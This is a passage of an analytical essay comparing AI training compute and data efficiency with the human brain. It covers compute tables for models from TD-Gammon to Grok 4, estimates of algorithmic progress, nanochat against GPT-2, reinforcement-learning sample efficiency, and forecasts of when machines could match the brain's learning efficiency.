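Nobody has shown that a 12.9-fold saving would apply to a model the size of Kimi K2. If it did, the model's training data would fall from nearly 80,000 times an 18-year-old's to about 6,000 times. The Slowrun models allow a more direct comparison because they train on 100 million tokens, which is somewhat less language than a 12-year-old has heard. The June ensemble scored 49% on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing would score about 25%.

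Even the June run used only about 3 × 10^13 FLOP for each distinct token in its training set, roughly a hundredth of what a brain performs per word at Carlsmith's central estimate. People might therefore need less data partly because their brains do more computation on each experience.

Giving present methods as much computation as a brain would probably not help much. If the trend between 256 and 960 passes continued, a hundred times as many operations would raise the data saving only from 12.9-fold to about 17-fold. That trend rests on just two points, but the projected saving is far short of people's efficiency, and the results of Kim and colleagues also level off at a small saving even with unlimited computation. Like the scaling-law limit on larger networks, this suggests that people's efficiency depends on using computation differently.

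Better methods have already achieved more than extra passes have. Mandal and colleagues matched the loss of an earlier 256-pass ensemble with about 56 passes and no additional data. This was a 4.6-fold reduction in passes, but each pass took more operations, so the reduction in computation was closer to threefold.

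## Do machines that match people perform more operations than a brain?

Some machines already match people at particular tasks, so one can compare their training compute with the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime. The research group Epoch AI publishes estimates for systems going back to 1950. The last column of the table shows how long a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would take to perform as many operations.

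| System | Year | Task | Training compute (FLOP) | Human lifetimes | Brain time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | 1992 | Backgammon | 1.8 × 10^13 | 1/56 billion | 0.02 seconds |
| Pluribus | 2019 | Poker | 6.6 × 10^16 | 1/15 million | 66 seconds |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Go | 6.5 × 10^20 | 1/1,500 | 8 days |
| AlphaGo Lee | 2016 | Go | 1.9 × 10^21 | 1/530 | 22 days |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | StarCraft | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1/9 | 3.5 years |
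| GPT-3 | 2020 | Language | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1/3 | 10 years |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | Language | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3 | 95 years |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Language | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 | 670 years |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | Language | 2.1 × 10^26 | 210 | 6,700 years |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | Language | 5.0 × 10^26 | 500 | 16,000 years |

Every game program in the table, as well as GPT-3, used fewer operations than a brain performs in a lifetime. Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker, used about as many as a brain performs in a minute. The largest language models passed 10^24 FLOP in 2021, and xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run, used 500 times that amount. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

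Carlsmith's plausible range for a lifetime of brain computation is 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. On these estimates, both versions of AlphaGo used less than a lifetime across that whole range, and GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 used more. For the systems in between, the result depends on where in the range the true value lies. GPT-3 would have used 31 lifetimes at the low end, and GPT-4 a fifth of one at the high end.

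The machine totals are also uncertain. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), an earlier Epoch report, put AlphaGo Zero above 10^23 FLOP, more than 150 times the figure in the table. The report described Google's Meena, which Epoch puts at 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, as the next model of similar scale, so AlphaGo Zero was probably under 10^24 FLOP even by the older estimate.

Companies rarely publish totals for their newest models. According to the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic says its leading models have mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. That is at most 100 lifetimes, or a fifth of Grok 4's total. A commenter points out that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, and that Mythos and Fable may have used more. One outside guess for Mythos 5 is 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 1,300 lifetimes.

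Epoch AI counts only a model's final training run and leaves out the experiments that led up to it, just as a brain's lifetime compute leaves out evolution.

### Does ability follow the total?

In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI hardware, proposed that the abilities of the best systems are proportional to how many operations they perform while learning. The rule assumes an efficient design whose memory grows with its data. To support it, he listed eight brains or parts of brains alongside nine networks.

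| Brain or network | Operations while learning | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 | Life as a roundworm |
| Digit classifier | 10^14 | Reading handwritten digits |
| DQN | 4 × 10^15 | Atari games |
| Honey bee | 10^17 | General control of a body |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10^17 | Sorting photographs |
| Lizard | 10^19 | General control of a body |
| Deep Speech 2 | 4 × 10^19 | Recognising speech |
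| AlphaGo | 5 × 10^20 | Professional-level Go |
| CLIP | 10^21 | Many visual tasks |
| Monkey's visual cortex | 10^21 | Primate vision |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 | Ambush, play, curiosity |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 | Using tools, planning |
| VPT | 5 × 10^22 | Minecraft |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | Many language tasks |
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10^23 | Many language tasks |
| Human language areas | 10^24 | Human language |
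| Whole human brain | 10^25 | General intelligence |

Each total is the number of operations per second or per step, multiplied by the length of the learning period. A honey bee has about 10^9 synapses, which Cannell counts as operating 100 times a second. It matures in about 10^6 seconds, so its total is 10^17. His total for a person is ten times the usual 10^24 because he treats the brain as equivalent to an artificial network running at 10^16 FLOP/s. He also includes the computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum. They performed the equivalent of 5 × 10^28 operations but learned nothing, so the rule applies only to operations that go into learning.

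The list is least convincing when it compares a brain with a network. It places AlphaGo between a lizard and a cat, but no single test would work for both AlphaGo, which plays Go, and a lizard, which catches flies. Cannell suspects that most people would rank DQN near a honey bee or perhaps a lizard, and VPT near a cat. Someone else could reasonably put DQN far below a bee, which has to fly, find flowers and get home. Comparisons between networks that do the same kind of work, such as AlexNet and CLIP, are more convincing.

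The long-finned pilot whale is also a problem for the rule. It has about two and a half times as many neurons in its cortex as a person, and Cannell says it may have more synapses in total. It matures about 50% faster, but if its synapses increase in proportion to those neurons, its brain would still perform at least as many operations before adulthood as a person's. Cannell attributes the difference in ability partly to the whale's surroundings, because the open ocean offers little to learn from and few chances to use tools. If that's right, the number of operations isn't enough to predict ability.

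The same is true of recent models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but observers did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some suspect that Grok 4 lacked improvements in method that other companies had made. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

Many published compute totals can't be used to test the rule. When a company discloses too little about a language model, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from its benchmark scores. Using those estimates to show that scores follow compute would be circular.

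Cannell's list covers 14 orders of magnitude, and his rule may well be a decent guide over that range. But his totals for brains are uncertain by about one order of magnitude, so the list can't show whether a machine needs ten times as many operations as a person or a tenth as many.

### One model and many specialists

A general model is harder to compare with a person than a Go program is. It can draft a contract in Portuguese, fix a Fortran program and list the causes of a rare symptom, and hardly anyone can do all three. But it may lack abilities that nearly everyone has, such as clearing a table or getting better at a job over several months.

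Suppose a model took 10^26 FLOP to train and matches specialists in 1,000 fields. The number of fields is invented to show how much the answer depends on what one compares the model with.

| Human comparison | Operations by human brains | Model's total divided by people's |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10^24 | 100 |
| 1,000 specialists, one lifetime each | 10^27 | 0.1 |
| One 20-year upbringing, plus five years of study for each field | 1.6 × 10^26 | 0.6 |

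The third row is the fairest for crediting the model's breadth, because it doesn't count childhood a thousand times. But with 100 fields instead of 1,000, the model would have used six times as many operations as the people. Nobody knows how to count fields, and a model that knows a field's textbooks can't necessarily do its work. In Hong's tests at Epoch, even the best models fell short of what the group expects of an employee.

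Missing abilities are a bigger problem than breadth. If a model can't do something that a job requires, its training total is only the compute used to train an incomplete worker. Adding the missing ability might take a small change of method or a thousand times as much compute, and we can't tell which from the total.

The count of human operations can also be too low. A commenter in a forum discussion of brain efficiency pointed out that one training run can produce a champion Go program, while producing a human champion requires training at least tens of thousands of children in full-time Go schools, and almost all of them fail. If 10,000 children study for three years, their brains perform nearly 10^27 operations, about 500,000 times AlphaGo Lee's total. Another commenter replied that Go professionals also cook, file their taxes and see in three dimensions. The children who fail also learn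 a lot, so not all their operations should be counted toward producing the champion.

### Sharing the training among copies

A company can train a model once and run many copies of it, while educating a person produces one worker. As Dwarkesh Patel says, even a fully trained person can work on only one project at a time. If 100 copies of the 10^26 FLOP model each do one person's work, training took as many operations per worker as a brain performs in a lifetime. With a million copies, it took 10^20 FLOP per worker, which a brain performs in about 28 hours.

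A million copies is a plausible number. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it. Stewart (2026) reports an estimate in *The Epoch Brief* that up to nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models.

Dividing by the number of copies is the right way to estimate what a machine worker costs. It doesn't help forecast when a company could train the first one, because the company must pay for the whole run before it has anything to copy. It also doesn't make the model a better learner, since the same division would lower the figure for a brain just as much if people could copy what it had learned.

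### Operations per second in use

People speak at about 150 words a minute and read at about 240, or roughly 3.3 and 5.3 tokens per second. The table covers Moonshot's two models and a deliberately high case, using the usual 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Patel estimates that the largest models have roughly 5 trillion parameters, and the high case, in the last row, is a hypothetical model of that size that uses every parameter on every token.

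| Model | FLOP per token | FLOP/s at speaking speed | FLOP/s at reading speed | Reading rate divided by brain's 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 6.5 × 10^10 | 2.2 × 10^11 | 3.5 × 10^11 | 1/2,900 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.1 × 10^11 | 6.9 × 10^11 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1/900 |
| 5 trillion parameters, all in use | 10^13 | 3.3 × 10^13 | 5.3 × 10^13 | 1/19 |

Kimi K3 could read 100 times as fast as a person while performing about a ninth as many operations per second as the central estimate for the brain. It would need more operations per second for very long texts. If only a tenth of the brain's operations counted toward reading, K3 would still perform about a ninetieth as many at a person's reading speed.

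In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes made a similar comparison with GPT-3. He supposed that a tenth of the cortex performs 10^13 FLOP/s and takes about 0.3 seconds to think a thought, which he considered vaguely similar to running GPT-3 forwards and backwards once. By his figures, GPT-3 needs a tenth as many operations as that part of the cortex. But he put the two passes at 3 × 10^11 FLOP, and the usual formula gives about 10^12, which would reduce GPT-3's advantage to threefold.

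Models can be this small partly because developers train them on so much data. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a network half the size of Chinchilla could reach the same loss with 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training it would take about 30% more operations, but running it would take half as many per token. Counting both training and use, the smaller network would need fewer operations once it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens in use. A million copies reading at human speed would process that many in less than a week. A developer with many users therefore has good reason to choose the smaller network, even though it needs more training data.

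Long reasoning reduces the saving. A brain performs 6 × 10^17 operations in ten minutes, enough for Kimi K3 to write about 2.9 million tokens. One chain of reasoning with 100,000 tokens would use far fewer operations than the brain, but 30 such attempts would use slightly more. GPT-6 Astra cost hundreds of dollars per ARC-AGI-3 game, which suggests that hard tasks can take a lot of computation.

Search can greatly increase the number of operations a chess program performs. Byrnes quotes a 2018 remark by Christiano that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess much better than a person. Byrnes thinks the network in a program like AlphaZero has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. But the program runs its network on many positions before each move. Since it applies most of its parameters once for each of the 64 squares, a network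 with 50 million parameters needs about 6 × 10^9 FLOP per position. At 60,000 positions a second, roughly AlphaZero's speed, it would perform 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, nearly half the brain's rate. Matching a good human player would take much less search.

None of these systems can do everything a person can. Byrnes thinks 10^14 FLOP/s would be more than enough for one that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and in 2023 he gave a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC of the time could run such a system at human speed. He expects that engineers who understood the brain's learning method could program it directly, using perhaps a hundredth of the operations needed to simulate neurons. He compares this to imitating an old games console that ran at 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to reproduce the console perfectly on a 3-gigahertz PC, but rougher imitations had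 run the same games on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus disagreed. Their median estimate at the time was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, even five years after the first machine to match people. Byrnes lists ways he might be wrong, and the first is that researchers might miss an important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with scale. This is close to the claim that worse learning produces a system that needs more compute to run. Present language models learn much less efficiently than people but still run on fewer operations per second than a brain, which counts against the claim for the tasks they can do. Byrnes's worry could still apply to the abilities they lack.

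### Training compared with a year of work

Karnofsky's ratio of training compute to a year's running compute, several hundred million for AI against Byrnes's 20 for a human engineer, comes from Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog. He took a training run of 10^30 FLOP from Cotra's framework and assumed that the finished system would run at 10^14 FLOP/s:

10^30 FLOP / 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years.

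Actual models fall between the two. Training Kimi K2 took about as many operations as running it at human reading speed for 280,000 years. If the training lasted three months, the same chips could in principle run about 1.1 million copies at that speed, which is similar to the number Amodei expects.

For an ordinary language model, the ratio doesn't depend on the size of the network. Dividing the 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token by the 2 FLOP for each token in use gives

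training compute / compute for a year of use = 3 × training tokens / tokens processed in a year.

A high ratio therefore shows mainly that a model learned from a lot of data, and we can't tell from it whether the model used more operations than a brain. GPT-3's ratio at reading speed is about 5,300, more than 250 times the engineer's, but training GPT-3 took only a third as many operations as a human brain performs in a lifetime.

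## How fast is learning efficiency improving?

Every year, machines need less computation to reach a given level of performance, but it is much less clear that they need less data. A developer can save computation without getting more out of each example, so the fall in computation doesn't show that machines are learning from fewer examples, though people often cite it as if it did. Kimi K2, for instance, uses only a few of its experts on each token, which saves operations without reducing the amount of text it trains on.

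### Estimating the fall in compute

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Researchers estimate it from each model's training compute, performance and release date. The simplest method is to pick a level of performance and track the smallest amount of compute that has reached it. If that amount falls from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP in a year, progress was tenfold. The alternative is to fit a formula that predicts performance from compute and date.

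In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted such formulas to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement a year. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of two- to sixfold a year, also from a 2024 study.

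Models grew while methods improved, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The formulas also wrongly assume that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, who led the study, now takes seriously an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that correcting this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

Even so, Ho's own estimate has gone up. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he guesses that progress is about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. He calls the evidence shoddy and says his guess might change from day to day. One of his checks compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that used about as much training compute but does much better on a general knowledge exam. That comparison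 suggests only two- to fivefold progress a year.

Estimates based on a few models can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to about 240 million-fold (5^12) a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), another paper led by Ho, warns in an appendix against treating this as a real improvement in methods. Its main estimate is a sixfold saving a year.

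### Catching up with earlier models

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Scher applied the simple method to models from 2023 to 2025, measuring performance by an average of ten benchmarks and drawing a separate trend line for each level of ability. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and an average weighted towards the lines Scher trusted most fell about 60-fold. Scher's overall guess for the coming year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

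As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year.

However, the trend lines range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest starts with Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for its ability. About a week later, Anthropic released a model of similar ability that is thought to have used much less, but methods had not improved tenfold in that week. One critic thought that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model accounted for the whole result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the objection was wrong, but still thought the method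 overestimates progress, because later models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks and many do more computation when answering.

Matching an existing ability is also easier than reaching it first. A developer can distil a large model into a small one, and the small model's training compute then leaves out the compute used to train the large one. For example, Ho mentions DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Scher's estimate is therefore useful for predicting how soon other companies can copy an ability, but less so for predicting how much compute a new one will take.

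### Gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues' threefold rate compounds to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind this gain. They removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so multiplying individual results can greatly exaggerate progress.

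They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high level of error to 29-fold at a lower one. This happens when error falls faster with compute for one design than for the other. Suppose the avoidable loss is a/C^p for the old design and b/C^q for the new one, where C is training compute and q is larger than p. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old design needs

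(a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

times as much. The exponent q/p − 1 is positive, so the saving keeps growing as developers use more compute, even if nobody invents anything else.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP. They estimated that switching to transformers had saved a factor of 352 by then. The Chinchilla correction, which told developers to use more data for a network of a given size, saved another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted came to 2.6:

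352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

That is 2.1-fold a year over 11 years. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction, which both help more at larger scale, account for 88% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. Without them, progress would have been about 9% a year.

These figures depend on a long extrapolation, since the largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the 2023 models. A small error in p or q therefore changes the result a lot. The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, about twice the revised figure. The experiments also left out improvements in data, and large LSTMs have not had the years of tuning that transformers have had.

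Still, the result shows that a yearly rate can be misleading, because it depends on the baseline. Suppose developers keep training the same kind of transformer with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its advantage over LSTMs would grow by about 63% a year, so someone who measures from 2012 would report rapid progress even though nobody had improved the method. Measured against a plain transformer, a version with experts would keep a constant twofold advantage, and the rate of progress would be zero.

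One of Byrnes's readers doubted that this explains the estimate by Ho and colleagues, whose data include many transformers trained with similar amounts of compute in different years. Comparing those models should show whether the later ones are better. But compute and date are so closely correlated in the data that it may not be possible to separate their effects.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) acknowledges that past progress mostly favoured large training runs. In an extreme version of its model, better algorithms stop helping once compute stops growing. That might change if compute became scarce, because researchers would have more reason to improve small runs. Transformers also may not be the last big change of this kind. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes changes to the network, including making it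 larger during training, whose savings also increase with scale.

### Better methods or better data?

Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He credits mixture-of-experts networks with a two- to threefold improvement, several smaller changes with less than 1.5-fold together, and tricks that Gundlach and colleagues did not test with perhaps another twofold. Byrnes says he is not an expert on training language models. His earlier estimate was three- to fivefold, and he raised it after readers pointed out things he had missed. He separately counts changes that let models handle long texts, because he doesn't know how much they are worth.

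He also doubts Amodei's 2025 guess that better methods bring about a fourfold gain a year, and suspects that some gains are counted twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of chip capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40% because the chips have to exchange more data. If its engineers raise the share back to 60%, that is a 1.5-fold improvement. But the company is only using its chips as well as before, so anyone who also counts the new chips in full has already included that gain.

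Beren Millidge (2025), an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better training data explains most of the rest. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this to Qwen3's training set, which is larger and contains a lot of artificial mathematics, programs and exam questions aimed at the abilities that benchmarks test. Llama 2 may well know more about subjects that benchmarks don't cover, such as obscure internet forums of 2008. Millidge admits that he is relying on experience rather than detailed evidence, and suggests testing his claim by training old and new designs on old and new data.

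In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published model design and a public collection of text to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained combinations of these with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Six years of better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while better model designs reduced it only 3.7-fold. Together, the newest design and data reduced it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, well below the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give.

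The largest known training run used 50 million times as much compute as these models. Patel and Han point out that data quality may matter more for small networks, which have little room to store useless information. Better designs may matter more at large scale, partly because some stop big training runs from breaking down, a benefit that experiments with small models can't detect. The tests also favour ordinary English prose, so datasets with a lot of program code or legal text may look worse than they are.

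The estimates so far measure different things over different periods:

| Estimate | Period | Performance measured by | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Ten easy tests | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Predicting text | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Predicting text | 3-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Up to 2025 | Many benchmarks | 6-fold |
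| Ho's guess in 2026 | Recent years | General ability, with post-training | 10-fold |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Ten benchmarks | 16- to 60-fold |

The higher figures mostly come from recent models and from benchmarks, which developers can prepare for. They also include at least some of the gains from post-training, which Patel and Han's experiment leaves out. Post-training may therefore have sped up progress, but some of the difference probably comes from developers training models for the benchmarks.

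Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined four estimates of annual improvement and got about 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli gave half the weight to an estimate based on falling prices, which covers running models rather than training them. The four estimates ranged from 9% a year, which excludes gains that grow with scale, to 3.2-fold a year. In Tadepalli's simulations of whether AI research could speed itself up without more hardware, uncertainty about the rate of improvement mattered more than all the other inputs combined.

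### Nanochat and GPT-2

A small model called nanochat shows how these gains combine. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote the program that trains it, and in 2026 it matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 chips for a week. At $8 per chip-hour, that cost

32 chips × 168 hours × $8 ≈ $43,000.

Training nanochat takes three hours on a server with eight newer chips and costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests a possible breakdown of the saving. The yearly figures in the table assume steady progress over seven years.

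| Source of saving | Total | Per year | Reduces FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6-fold | 1.29-fold | No |
| Software that makes better use of the chips | 2.5-fold | 1.14-fold | No |
| Better learning algorithms | 5-fold | 1.26-fold | Yes |
| Better data | 8-fold | 1.35-fold | Yes |
| All together | 600-fold | 2.5-fold | – |

Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend. Byrnes chose the others partly so that they would multiply to 600, but they are plausible. GPT-2 learned from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to, while nanochat learned from a large collection of pages selected for their educational value. Seven months later, Patel and Han's experiment gave similar results, with a 3.7-fold gain from better designs and a 12-fold gain from better data.

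On these figures, the price fell 600-fold, but the number of operations fell only about 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year. Most of that 40-fold reduction came from better training material rather than a better learning method. Similarly, a student who passes an exam after reading one good textbook instead of eight poor ones hasn't become a faster learner. Measuring improvement in the learning method requires comparing old and new methods on the same material.

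### Reinforcement learners need less practice

Games make this comparison easier because they stay the same from year to year. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, counted the samples that algorithms needed to reach a given score. A sample is one step of experience, such as a frame of an Atari game. Dorner read the numbers off the learning curves in published papers and calculated how quickly the best result improved.

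| Task | Time for sample efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Atari games | 10 to 18 months |
| Controlling simulated bodies, with positions and speeds supplied | 5 to 24 months |
| Controlling simulated bodies from pictures | 4 to 9 months |

During the same period, researchers used far more data. The largest Atari projects went from 200 million frames per game (38 days of play) to 90 billion (47 years). The researchers were aiming for higher scores, and simulated play was easy to generate.

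Some of the gains in sample efficiency came from extra computation. Researchers made an agent called Rainbow more than ten times as sample-efficient, mainly by updating its network more often. One version did 32 times as much computation per frame, so if it needed a tenth as many frames, its total computation would have risen about threefold. Dorner found that most improvements needed much less extra computation than this.

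Later results suggest that progress continued for a while. On the median game of the 26-game Atari test, EfficientZero did better in 2021 than DQN had in 2015 while using 1/500 as many frames, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months. In 2022 DeepMind matched human performance on all 57 Atari games with 1/200 of the play it had needed in 2020. But the best scores after two hours of play on the 26-game test have hardly improved since 2021, and progress had also stalled in 2016.

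The early trends could not have lasted anyway. On one walking task, Dorner's trend line implied that a machine would learn the task from a single frame within six and a half years, which Dorner called almost certainly impossible. Researchers chose these tasks partly because they were making progress on them, and a doubling time measured on Atari games may not apply to robots or language.

### Are language models better learners than they were?

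Patel doubts that language models have become much more sample-efficient in training over the last few years, and thinks most of their progress comes from more and better data. He argues that open models could not stay within about four months of the best closed ones if secret training methods were the main cause of progress. A competitor can train on a model's answers but can't discover its training settings from them. This is some evidence for his view, but methods spread too, since Moonshot and DeepSeek publish many of theirs.

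His experiment with Han is better evidence. If smaller networks and less text contribute equally to a compute saving, cutting training compute by a factor of f cuts data by a factor of √f. The 3.7-fold gain from better designs would then mean about 1.9 times less text over six years, and Byrnes's upper limit of tenfold since 2018 would mean about three times less. These figures are rough, because mixture-of-experts designs reduce the operations per token and other changes may save mostly data, but both savings are tiny compared with the gap between models and people.

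Ho and his co-authors found some evidence on the other side. When they tried to separate savings in data from savings in network size, most of the progress seemed to come from data. However, the uncertainty was very large, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. The savings could also reflect better text rather than better learning.

The experiments with a fixed amount of training text are harder to dismiss. GPT-BERT, a 2024 design, beat GPT-2 on the BLiMP grammar test after training on a tenth as many words, and entries to the NanoGPT Slowrun more than tripled their data efficiency in four months. Big developers have had little reason to use such methods.

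So Patel is probably right about how companies have trained their large models, but wrong if he means that researchers cannot make language models learn from less data. His claim also covers only training. In 2026, trained models became much better at learning new tasks from their input, as their scores on ARC-AGI-3 show.

### The trend that matters for the argument about brains

The argument that machines need more compute because they learn less efficiently is about the number of operations, so the fall in training compute is directly relevant to it. Suppose a future model matches Kimi K2 after training on as much text but with a tenth of the compute. The gap in data will be just as large, but the model will have used only about half as many operations as an 18-year-old's brain, instead of five times as many. It doesn't matter to this argument whether the reduction came from a better algorithm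 or better text.

It matters whether the savings apply to what machines still can't do. The published rates measure how much less compute it takes to repeat what an earlier model did, often with data that developers prepared for the purpose. Nobody can prepare a training set for what a new employee at a particular company will find out in the next six months. For that kind of learning, the relevant trend is how much more machines learn from the same experience, and the evidence of progress there is much weaker. A forecaster should also leave out savings that come only from comparing ever larger transformers with LSTMs, since developers already use transformers.

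## When would present trends reach the brain's learning efficiency?

Suppose a company trains a machine that can do a person's job, and the training takes far more than the 10^24 FLOP a human brain performs in a lifetime. The time until later machines can learn the same job with no more operations than a brain depends on the ratio between those two amounts and on how fast the compute needed for the training falls each year. Depending on the inputs, the answer can be anything from one year to more than fifty.

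### From a gap to a number of years

Forethought estimated the gap in August 2025, while working out how far AI could improve without more hardware. It imagined AI that could replace each of a company's AI researchers with 30 equally capable copies, all thinking 30 times as fast. It supposed that training this AI would take 10^28 FLOP, so the gap is

10^28 / 10^24 = 10^4,

or four orders of magnitude. Forethought widened this to a range of two to six, because both numbers are uncertain.

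The 10^28 FLOP figure is a guess about a future training run. The largest known run, Grok 4, used a twentieth as much. Five months earlier, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) had assumed 10^29 FLOP, supposing that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That assumption made the gap five orders of magnitude, although machines' learning efficiency had not changed.

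If the compute needed falls by the same factor every year, the gap closes after

log(gap) / log(yearly factor)

years. The table applies this to the rates from the estimates of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly fall in training compute | Gap of 100 | Gap of 10,000 | Gap of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 10-fold | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3-fold | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| 2.1-fold | 6 | 12 | 19 |
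| 1.3-fold | 18 | 35 | 53 |

(The first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues implied 2.23-fold instead of 2.1-fold, which would close the middle gap in 11 to 12 years.)

The years in the table count from when the first such machine exists. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, somebody could reach 10^28 FLOP in about 2027. If that were enough to build the first such machine, the middle column implies that machines would reach the brain's level in 2031 with tenfold progress a year, 2035 with threefold and 2062 with 1.3-fold.

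Forethought counts each order of magnitude as one year of progress, because "effective compute", which combines more computing power with better software, has grown about tenfold a year. But Forethought attributes only half of that progress to software. Buying more chips doesn't reduce the number of operations a machine needs, so the relevant rate is half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold. At that rate, a 10,000-fold gap would take eight years to close.

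Uncertainty about the brain's computing rate matters as much to the forecast as uncertainty about the trend. Carlsmith's plausible range puts a lifetime of brain computation between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, so a training run of 10^28 FLOP uses 100 to 1 million times as much. The outer columns of the table show these two gaps. The larger gap takes three times as long to close as the smaller one at any rate of progress. Slowing progress from tenfold to 2.1-fold a year also roughly triples the wait. Even if the trend were known exactly, the estimate would therefore span 2 to 6 years at tenfold a year, or 6 to 19 years at 2.1-fold.

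### Savings that shrink as training runs do

Closing the gap requires doing the same job with less and less compute, but some of the measured efficiency gains occur only in large training runs.

The transformer's advantage over LSTMs shows how much this could matter. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it grows by 63% a year while the compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold, so each tenfold increase in compute makes the saving about 2.2 times larger. Suppose that future methods follow the same pattern, and that they save a factor of 10,000 in a run of 10^28 FLOP:

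1. With 10^28 FLOP, the new methods produce a model that the old ones would need 10^32 FLOP to match.
2. To close the gap, though, the new methods have to match what the old ones did with 10^28.
3. If the saving were the same at every scale, this would take 10^24 FLOP.
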